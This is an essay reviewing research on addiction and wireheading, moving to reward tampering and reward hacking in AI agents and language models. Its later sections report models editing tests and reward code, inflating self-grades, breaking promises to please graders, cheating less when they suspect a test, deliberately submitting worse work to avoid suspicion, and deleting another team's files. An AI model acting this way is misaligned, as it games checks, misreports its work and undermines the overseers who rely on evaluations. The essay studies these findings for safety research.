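Someone who starts using and never stops gets 6 points in the first year, then 2, 0 and −1 in the next three, and eventually settles close to −2 a year. Someone who never starts gets 0 every year. But quitting after long use, when the stock is near 2, would bring −12, −6 and −3 points in the first three years. Even a user who regrets starting may therefore prefer to continue.

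The best plan depends on patience. Suppose each year counts for a fixed fraction of the year before:

| Weight on next year, compared with this year | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below about 86% | Start, and keep using |
| Between about 86% and 91% | Never start, but keep using if already dependent |
| Above about 91% | Never start, and quit if already dependent |

Everyone in the table predicts the future perfectly. An impatient person still chooses dependence, and a more vivid forecast wouldn't change that decision. In the middle row, a person who would never have chosen to start might become dependent on painkillers after an operation and then see no reason to stop.

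The theory predicts that smokers will cut down today if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported evidence of this in American cigarette sales. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed in 2004 that the same kind of statistical test, applied to Canadian data, made milk look like a rational addiction. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi had already pointed out that people who plan ahead but keep giving in to temptation would also respond to future prices.

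Self-binding is harder for the theory to explain. Becker and Murphy's addict has consistent preferences over time, so he would never pay to take an option away from his future self. He might still buy a medicine that weakened his craving, since that would make quitting less painful.

### Binding oneself

Some gamblers limit their own future choices through self-exclusion schemes. They ask a casino to turn them away for a fixed period, often with a legal penalty if they come back. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that between 9% and 17% of the country's problem gamblers had excluded themselves. Some Canadian estimates are lower.

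The ban doesn't remove the desire to gamble, and many people still act on that desire. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) surveyed people signing up for a ban at a Quebec casino, about a quarter of whom had signed up before. Of those repeat users, 30% said they had stopped gambling completely during their earlier ban, but 36% had gone back to the casino while it was in force, and half had gambled on other games. People whose first ban didn't work are probably more likely to sign up again, so the failure rate among all users may be lower.

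Disulfiram, a medicine for alcohol dependence, works by a similar threat. It blocks the breakdown of alcohol, so drinking makes the patient flushed and sick. A person who takes it in the morning cannot drink comfortably that evening. The weakness of this method is that the person has to take it again the next day.

In an American trial, Richard Fuller and colleagues (1986) gave 605 men an effective dose of disulfiram, a dose too small to work, or none. After a year, the groups didn't differ significantly in how many men had stayed completely sober. Among the men who drank, those on the effective dose drank on fewer days. Only about a fifth of the patients took their treatment reliably. In every group, those who did were more likely to stay sober, so taking the pill was partly a sign of determination the men already had. Later trials in which somebody watched patients take the drug had better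 results.

### Weakening the craving

Naltrexone makes alcohol less rewarding for many drinkers by blocking opioid receptors in the brain. It can be given as a monthly injection, so patients don't have to decide each day whether to take it. The effect is modest. In a meta-analysis cited in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026), patients given the injection had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than those given a placebo.

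GLP-1 medicines, which imitate a gut hormone and which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, may do more. Klausen and colleagues recruited 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and were seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder, and offered them all talking therapy. Half also received weekly injections of semaglutide, a GLP-1 medicine, for 26 weeks, and the other half received injections of salt water. The participants wore blindfolds and listened to music during the injections, so that they couldn't tell from the click of the semaglutide pen which one they were getting.

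The semaglutide and placebo groups both started with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. The semaglutide group fell to about 5 and the placebo group to about 9, and a blood marker of alcohol use supported the patients' reports. Scores on a 30-point craving scale fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, so many patients could probably guess which treatment they were getting, even though the trial was blinded.

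Other trials have had weaker or mixed results:

- **Exenatide, an older GLP-1 medicine.** A 26-week trial with 127 patients found no overall reduction in heavy drinking days, according to *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*. The drug did seem to help the 30 patients with obesity, which is why the Copenhagen trial recruited only such people.
- **Low-dose semaglutide injections.** *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* describes a two-month trial with 48 people who weren't seeking treatment. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on the days they drank, but *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* notes that their average number of drinks per calendar day did not differ significantly from the placebo group's.
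- **Semaglutide pills.** An eight-week trial in Colorado enrolled heavy drinkers who wanted to cut back. As Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, reports, the pills didn't reduce craving in the main laboratory test, but they did reduce everyday cravings and heavy drinking days.

People who take a drug such as semaglutide to control their drinking are doing the reverse of wireheading. They could have the reward, but they weaken their desire for it because it interferes with other things they want. In the Copenhagen trial, 14 people dropped out of the placebo group, 5 of them because they were prescribed semaglutide. Some of those 5 may have wanted to lose weight more than to stop craving alcohol. Nobody knows exactly how the drug reduces drinking, so part of the effect may come from a general reduction in appetite.

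Some of these patients still want some of the reward. Axios' *GLP-1 pill could curb heavy drinking, CU Anschutz study finds* (2026) reports that Joseph Schacht, who led the Colorado trial, told his university's health service that most people with alcohol use disorder want control over their drinking rather than abstinence. In Frankfurt's terms, they want to keep the desire for a drink but don't want it to control their lives.

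Few people use any medicine for this purpose. Beth Han and colleagues (2021) estimated from a national survey that 1.6% of American adults with alcohol use disorder in 2019 had taken such a medicine in the past year. George Koob, who directs the US institute for alcohol research and worked on the Copenhagen trial, called the approved drugs "vastly underutilized" in NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026). Even among the Copenhagen patients, most of whom had severe alcohol use disorder, only 18% had ever tried disulfiram and 2% naltrexone.

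Low use of these drugs shows that most people with a harmful desire don't edit it, even when they could do so partially. The drinkers who don't take the drugs aren't necessarily willing addicts, because many never hear of them, can't get them, or don't think they have a problem. The Copenhagen trial ended when the injections did, so it can't show whether the patients' cravings came back or whether the patients would have kept choosing to suppress them.

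## Experiments that let a learning agent reach its own reward

Researchers can give artificial agents free control over their own reward systems, which they can't do with hundreds of people. They can often also work out how much reward other behaviour would have earned, so they can distinguish two explanations for wireheading. Tampering may be the optimum, where nothing else would earn the agent more, or it may be a learning failure, where doing the task would earn more but the agent hasn't learned to do it. A better learner should be more likely to tamper in the first case and less likely in the second.

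### Early experiments

In the *AIXIjs* grid world, an agent that could plan six steps ahead searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. When a tile that would let it alter its sensors came within six steps, the agent gave up the search, went straight there and never did anything useful again. The environment was designed so that tampering earned the most reward. The demonstration includes no success rates and no comparison between agents that plan different distances ahead.

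Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a "drug" to the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed earned 20 points and made the snake one square longer. The drug earned $k$ times as many points but added $u$ squares, which made the rest of the game harder. They derived two conditions under which an agent would take the drug even though it damaged the agent's prospects:

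$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma}>n^2-L_0,\qquad \frac{k}{u}<1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $n$ is the width of the board and $L_0$ is the snake's starting length. On the experiment's board, the right-hand side of the first condition is $64-4=60$. For the strongest drug tested, with $k=6$, $u=8$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the left-hand side is only 5.6, so the experiment doesn't meet the condition, although the paper treats it as met. A single dose of a drug that met both conditions would nearly fill the board.

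Agents that played with a worthless drug scored highest. Those offered a rewarding drug scored lower and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. Behzadan and colleagues suspected that these agents had settled on a mediocre policy that more exploration could have improved, which would make this a learning failure. The drug is an object in the game and the scoring works as designed, so this isn't wireheading as defined here.

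*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested agents in a simulated 3D world where tampering brought a much larger gain. The agents collected apples, and the system stored their reward as the distance between two blocks that they could push. Tampering was the optimal behavior because it raised the observed reward to roughly 300 times the normal level. A standard learner tampered in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth an average of 1.0 points, compared with 14.8 for a learner that could not reach its reward.

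The experimenters also trained a tampering detector and penalised the agent whenever the detector went off. The agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues reported that language models trained on a series of easy exploits, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear, could later edit their own reward function. In the final task, the user asked how many training episodes had taken place. No file contained the answer, but the model could access a mock copy of the code that calculated its reward and a test meant to detect changes to that code.

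McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave the same tasks to ordinary OpenAI models. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by falsely marking a checklist as complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again, it falsified the checklist in 2% of cases, and stronger models did so in up to 97%. But reflection alone never led a model to edit its reward function. GPT-4o mini did that only after training on its own successful exploits, and even then it happened in two of three training runs and was very rare. These tasks reward only the exploit, so they test whether a model will find and use it, not whether it would choose it over honest work that also earned a reward.

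### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave language models direct control of their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the self-grading condition, the model answered, graded itself from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In a second condition, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. In a third, it gave no grade. Wireheading meant grading its answers higher than they deserved.

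The best policy is for the model to always award itself full marks, which earns 1 per step and a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it instead grades one answer honestly, which earns at most $r$, and then returns to full marks, its total is at most $r+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by at least $1-r$. A model whose work deserves 0.2 therefore loses 0.8 each time it grades honestly. A better model loses less, but it still loses something unless its work is perfect.

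The models behaved much as this predicts. When Llama could control its reward on summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its work stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when Llama couldn't affect its reward. The grades it gave itself exceeded its true scores by about 0.92 on average. But the gap was about 0.55 even when the grades had no effect on reward, so control over the reward added only about 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, self-grading inflated the grades by only about 0.20.

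The grade was the whole reward, so a model earned the most by giving itself full marks, whether its answer was good or nonsense. It could do this without abandoning the task, and Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades while still getting 75% of the sums right.

### Loopholes and editable tests

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four "vulnerability games" in which language models could earn reward through a loophole that nobody told them to use. Two of the four are forms of wireheading:

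| Weak point | What models learned to do | Wireheading? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that depend on context | Appear safe only in situations that look like tests | No |
| An automatic quality measure | Copy text that raises the score | No |
| An exposed score field | Change the score | Yes |
| Self-evaluation | Overstate how likely their answers are to be correct | Yes, if the claim sets the reward |

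The models often found these loopholes, and their ordinary task performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. A developer who watches only task performance will miss the tampering in such cases, because the model still does the honest work. Some exploits also carried over to other games, though in limited ways, and passed to other models trained on the first model's output. In several cases, exploits were harder to remove when a model had learned them from reward than when it had copied them.

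*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can rewrite both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test that checks its answer. Its reward depends only on whether the test passes. A model that can solve a fraction $p$ of the puzzles gets an average reward of $p$ by working honestly and 1 by always tampering. The gain from tampering is therefore $1-p$, which shrinks as the model gets better at the puzzles and is zero for a perfect solver.

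Of eight models trained on this reward alone, only two learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated on about 60% of puzzles by changing the target to a number it could reach. The experimenters then gave models about 15,600 sample solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before training them by reward. In about 1.2% of the samples, o4-mini had cheated by rewriting the check when it couldn't find an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat from reward alone, cheated on 96% of puzzles after this combined training, almost always by making the test pass whatever the answer was.

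When the experimenters removed the cheating samples first, the same model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. It could have earned about 22 points more per hundred puzzles by tampering, so it failed to learn the policy that earned the most reward. Turner's argument predicts this for an agent that never tries the reward button. This protection is fragile, though, since fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to remove it. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), another team's model quickly learned from reward alone to rewrite the test in the same environment.

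### Agents that were satisfied without solving the task

Little research has examined the opposite learning failure, in which an agent tampers even though doing the task as intended would bring more reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied it with a reward modelled on hunger. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew steadily until the agent did something to relieve it. The agent's discomfort $D$ was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward was the fall in $D$.

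The agent can't collect more relief than it had discomfort to begin with, because all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75.$$

The agent earned a separate reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and the fewer steps it took, the larger the reward. For example, an agent that took 17 of the permitted 640 steps would earn about 0.98.

Metoyer then added a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it is wireheading, because it changes the numbers used to calculate the reward. The button shouldn't have stopped the agents from doing the task, because an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses. In each of 200 sample layouts, the best route that included one or two presses and reached the goal earned at least 1.46.

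The button nevertheless kept agents from learning in almost every run. Without it, agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs, and with it in only 2. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it. The agents with the button earned a total reward of only about 0.7, nearly all of it relief.

The trained agents are better described as having failed to learn the task than as having learned to wirehead, because they chose almost at random among the seven available actions. They pressed the button on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing purely at random would press on 14%.

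A small price on pressing reversed the result. In one set-up, the number of runs that solved the task, out of 20, changed as follows:

| Cost of each press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

In the same setup, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with needs but no button solved it in all 20. The relief signal therefore helped agents solve the task, but agents with a button to trigger it themselves did worse than agents with no relief signal.

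Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent choosing at random would press the button about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low and earn most of the available relief. The rare reward for reaching the goal would then have to compete with frequent small rewards for pressing. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps, but few learned to return to it reliably.

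This is good evidence that wireheading can come from weak learning, but not that a stronger learner would leave the button alone. The best policy presses the button once or twice and then goes on to the goal, so a stronger learner should do the same. These agents were capable of the task, since the same algorithm usually learned it when there was no button. Metoyer tested only one algorithm on two small tasks, and worked out the returns from the 200 layouts after the experiments had finished.

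Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, attribute several other exploits to poor exploration, and Metoyer considers their results the closest parallel. They trained language models of four sizes in text versions of grid worlds. In one, a boat earned points for crossing arrows on a circular track, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao treat this as a failure to find the better policy of completing laps, and estimate the best possible score at about 50. But they took that estimate from an earlier version of the game, which had a different episode length. An untrained model that completed laps received an observed reward of only about 24, close to the 22 or so received by the models that went back and forth.

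In another of these worlds, a short cut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. When the supervisor was away, the short cut earned more than going round, so more exploration would not have given a reward-maximiser a reason to stop taking it. The clearest learning failure, which involved neither tampering nor a loophole, came in a world where the agent had to reach a goal on an island. Small models learned to walk into the water because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering about.

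### Model size, training length and exploration

These experiments differ in what the reward favours and in whether they compare agents of different ability:

| Experiment | What would earn the most | Comparison of ability |
|---|---|---|
| *AIXIjs* | Tampering | None |
| Behzadan and colleagues | Probably a better policy than the agents learned | None |
| Uesato and colleagues | Tampering | Short-sighted and far-sighted agents, with different feedback |
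| McKee-Reid and colleagues | The exploit | Four models on the checklist, two on the reward function |
| Africa and Ting | Full marks, whatever the answer | None (two models of similar size) |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Tampering, unless the model solves every puzzle | Eight models from different families |
| Metoyer | One or two presses, then the goal | None |

Longer training generally makes tampering more likely when tampering increases reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when a copy of itself judged its answers to be right. Its accuracy improved at first, but with further training it learned to give wrong answers that the copy accepted, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answer for 1% of the questions prevented this. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards based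 on a model's own confidence or agreement with itself eventually failed whatever settings the experimenters used. Some models learned to give very short answers and others to repeat themselves.

Exploration makes tampering more likely when the agent would get more reward from an exploit it hasn't found, as with the models that reflected on their rewards. When the agent has settled for tampering that earns less reward than the task, exploration should make tampering less likely, but only if the agent can learn from what it finds. Metoyer's agents behaved almost randomly throughout training and still didn't learn from reaching the goal.

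Çağatan and Zhao told models to explore, but this only delayed the unsafe shortcut. They also rewarded randomness in the models' choice of words. A small bonus made almost no difference, and one ten times larger made the output nonsensical.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports more success with a model that earned reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model collapsed in every run when a bonus for variety was set at 80% of a calculated threshold, and in none when the bonus was about 20% above it. The bonus changes which behavior earns the most reward, as a penalty for pressing the button does, so its success doesn't show that the model had collapsed only because it explored too little.

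The evidence on model size is mixed. Stronger models falsified the checklist more often and after fewer rounds of reflection, but two models tried the reward-function task without extra training and neither succeeded. In the number puzzle, the larger Qwen models cheated most after seeing the tainted samples, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. Smaller models that had resisted at first began to cheat when the share of tainted samples was higher. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mixture of capacity, design and earlier training.

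Çağatan and Zhao made the cleanest comparison of size, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The boat exploit persisted at every size, and only the largest model solved the island world, in just one run. But neither task involves tampering. They tested their one tampering task, in which a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, only on models they hadn't trained.

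Planning ability also affects tampering. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the standard far-sighted agent tampered in 78% of episodes, while agents that considered only immediate approval tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning method. The short-sighted agents disturbed the blocks when they came across them but didn't go looking for them. They also received different feedback, so shorter planning may not explain the whole drop. Majha and colleagues' experiments with planning agents provide cleaner evidence that far-sighted reward-maximisers tamper more.

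All of this evidence on ability comes from tasks where the exploit yielded at least about as much reward as honest work. Nobody has varied ability in a task where the agent tampers but would get more reward by doing the work, so the prediction that better learners would tamper less there is untested. Metoyer's grid world would be a natural place to test it, because every run used the same network size, learning rate and setting for encouraging random choices.

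## Whether more capable AI models cheat more

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt ran an early systematic test of whether greater ability worsens reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. For these tasks they wrote nine flawed rewards, each close to the true aim but not identical to it. They varied the agents' ability by changing network size, training length, how finely the agents could choose their actions and how accurately they could observe their surroundings.

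The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse by the true aim, and sometimes the change was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stayed stopped on the ramp, because merging would have slowed the more numerous cars already on the highway. Suppose 20 cars are doing 30 metres per second and would all slow to 25 to let the agent in. If it merges, the 21 cars average 25. If it stays on the ramp, its own journey never ends, but the average speed is 28.6.

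Nobody would have predicted that jump by extending the trend from the small networks. But the agent did not tamper with the measurement of speed, so this is reward hacking, not wireheading. The flawed reward also favoured keeping the car parked, so a better learner was bound to get closer to doing that, as in most laboratory tampering experiments.

In late 2025, the evidence suggested that greater ability made language models cheat more too, even though they already know something about what people want when they start a task. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, concluded that models seemed to cheat more as they grew larger and more sophisticated. He cited a comparison by Zhong and colleagues in which GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate on coding. Its tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. A weak model that tried to rig a test and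 failed would have looked honest, so the ranking reflects both willingness to cheat and skill at it.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that wants to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that wants to do what its users intend, as long as the grader rewards what the users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. The study, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, works like this:

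1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code, such as building a list in a single compact line, and users prefer another, such as an explicit loop. They also describe the reverse.
2. A language model turns each party's supposed preference into about 4,600 invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. One copy of the model under study trains on the first world's documents and another copy trains on the second's. The documents cover only what each party wants, never how AI systems behave, so that neither copy has any behaviour to imitate.
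4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the compact style.

Let $f$ be the compact style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party. The measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often $f$ appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. If that copy uses the compact style 80% of the time and the other copy 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with the users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties has a gap of zero.

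The opposing party is essential because, in early trials without one, models that learned of one party's preference tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model might then adopt the compact style to please its users, assuming they agreed with the grader. Giving the users and the grader opposing preferences removes that explanation.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but capable models do not take such statements at face value. When a prompt contrasted the grader's taste with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

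To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned that way, so the change in the gap between two versions of a model is more informative than a single gap.

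### The o3 checkpoints

The main subject was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints (versions saved at successive points in training) from reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve the model's capabilities. None had received safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement.

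The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so greater sensitivity to everything in the documents does not fully explain the growth. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

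Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the exercise with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

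| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership would consider a broken promise a failure, works out that the grader runs unit tests, and then makes the promise with the stated intention of breaking it. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was also small early and large late.

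The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had trained on any documents, so the false belief that graders reward finishing didn't make an honest model dishonest. The larger change came in the other copy, which mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader valued honesty. This suggests that the original checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewarded finishing. Some of the drop may also have come from training on thousands of documents that raised the issue of honesty, since both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint.

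This is good evidence that the model became more reward-seeking during that run, but much weaker evidence that greater intelligence was the cause. The late checkpoint had received more reinforcement learning, which could have taught it directly what graders reward, and it was presumably also more able, so one run can't separate the two effects. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or have more chance to remember them because they reason for longer, and found that neither explained the rise. Those checks support the claim that attention to the grader increased, but they don't show that greater ability caused it.

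Another part of the study comes closer to separating them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the model had learned to edit the test files. Comparing it with the original holds the size and earlier training of the model constant:

| Model | Average gap before the reward-hacking training | Average gap afterwards |
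|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one cheat seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. Both models stayed the same size while the behaviour rewarded in training changed. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is much larger than gpt-oss-120b but its behaviour changed far less, though documents about OpenAI's graders and leadership may have had little relevance to it.

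### Thinking about the grader without cheating

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the same model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model playing a record-keeper is metagaming if it reasons about what program will score its answer.

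Metagaming became more common over the course of capabilities training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. The share of alignment test samples in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tests. The model also began to search its files for a grader. In one of the alignment tests, metagaming increased steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't just a result of longer reasoning.

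Cheating didn't rise with metagaming. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare throughout this period. In a test where the model could give a safety board different answers from the ones it had submitted privately, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended near where it started. Højmark and colleagues point out that a metagaming model need not be reward-seeking, because it might reason about the grader's preferences and then ignore or even oppose them. Cheating can also be a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, that involves no thought about the grader.

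Pan and colleagues' result therefore doesn't apply straightforwardly to language models. More training made o3 reason about its grader more, and follow the grader more when the two studies' tests forced a choice. Whether this leads to cheating depends on what the model predicts the grader will accept.

### Newer models that cheat less

Since then, the models on sale have begun to cheat much less often in public tests. The AI safety company Gray Swan publishes a record of such tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward-hacking test gives a model ordinary tasks to carry out as an agent and reports the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results from the same test. Putting the two together allows comparisons within each developer's range:

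| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The strongest models are not near the bottom of each group, where they would be if ability by itself made models cheat. Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and Sol, its cheaper model, cheat at almost the same rate. Fable 5.2 is stronger than Opus 5.5 but cheats at the same rate. The large differences are between generations. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more than any Gemini 4 model.

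A new generation of models is more capable than the last, but it has also had different safety training and perhaps better-designed training tasks, so the table doesn't show that greater capability reduces cheating either. It does show that developers can make models more capable and less prone to visible cheating at the same time. OpenAI's models are an example. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. GPT-6.2 Sol's low rate came five months later, though on a different test.

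Small differences in the table mean little. For Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide frequent cheating in one of them, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score only 4%. And Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as reward hacking: interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. Some of this behaviour has little to do with capturing a reward. For example, one agent that was supposed to free some space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

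Rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges. All but one of the models cheated, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions, and 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit to it when asked.

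So a low rate may partly reflect cheating that nobody caught. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can tell for certain whether a model has used one. However, a sufficiently capable model may recognise that a loophole was planted.

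### Whether a low rate means a different aim

Claude Fable 5.2 may be the first model to do so reliably. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher posting under that name describes a coding environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The researcher ran it with and without one extra line at the start of the prompt, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring how agents behave:

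| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Four days earlier, the same writer had argued that obvious signs of a test often didn't stop models from cheating. That is true of Fable 5.1 but not of Fable 5.2. If the newer model cheats less because it thinks someone is watching, its low scores on tests of cheating don't reliably show what it does elsewhere.

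The rate elsewhere could be higher than 34%. Suppose Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in half of the runs without the extra line, and cheated in 7% of those. For the average to be 34%, it would have had to cheat in 61% of the runs where it suspected nothing. Nobody knows the true share, so the calculation only shows how far suspicion could distort a measured rate.

But the line might have worked for a more innocent reason. A model that tries to follow people's wishes could treat it as a hint that shortcuts are unwelcome. Plain instructions had a similar effect on other models when Dreadnode listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate across its 22 models fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A better test would use two prompts to distinguish the explanations. One could forbid the shortcut while making it clear that nobody will check, and the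 other could announce a behavioural test without implying that the shortcut is wrong. The first should reduce cheating more if the model is following instructions, and the second if it is avoiding being caught.

The result also comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a wider set of planted opportunities, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Some transcripts that the automatic judge had marked as cheating looked like the judge's mistakes until peralice checked the code and found that Fable 5.2 had reported slightly different numbers from the ones it used. The model also exploited an accidental flaw in a task from a public benchmark. It seemed to peralice to lie and take advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and to have improved mainly on planted opportunities that it could tell apart from ordinary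 work.

OpenAI ran into the same uncertainty with o3. Its metagaming report compares the late checkpoint with the version that went into use after safety training:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

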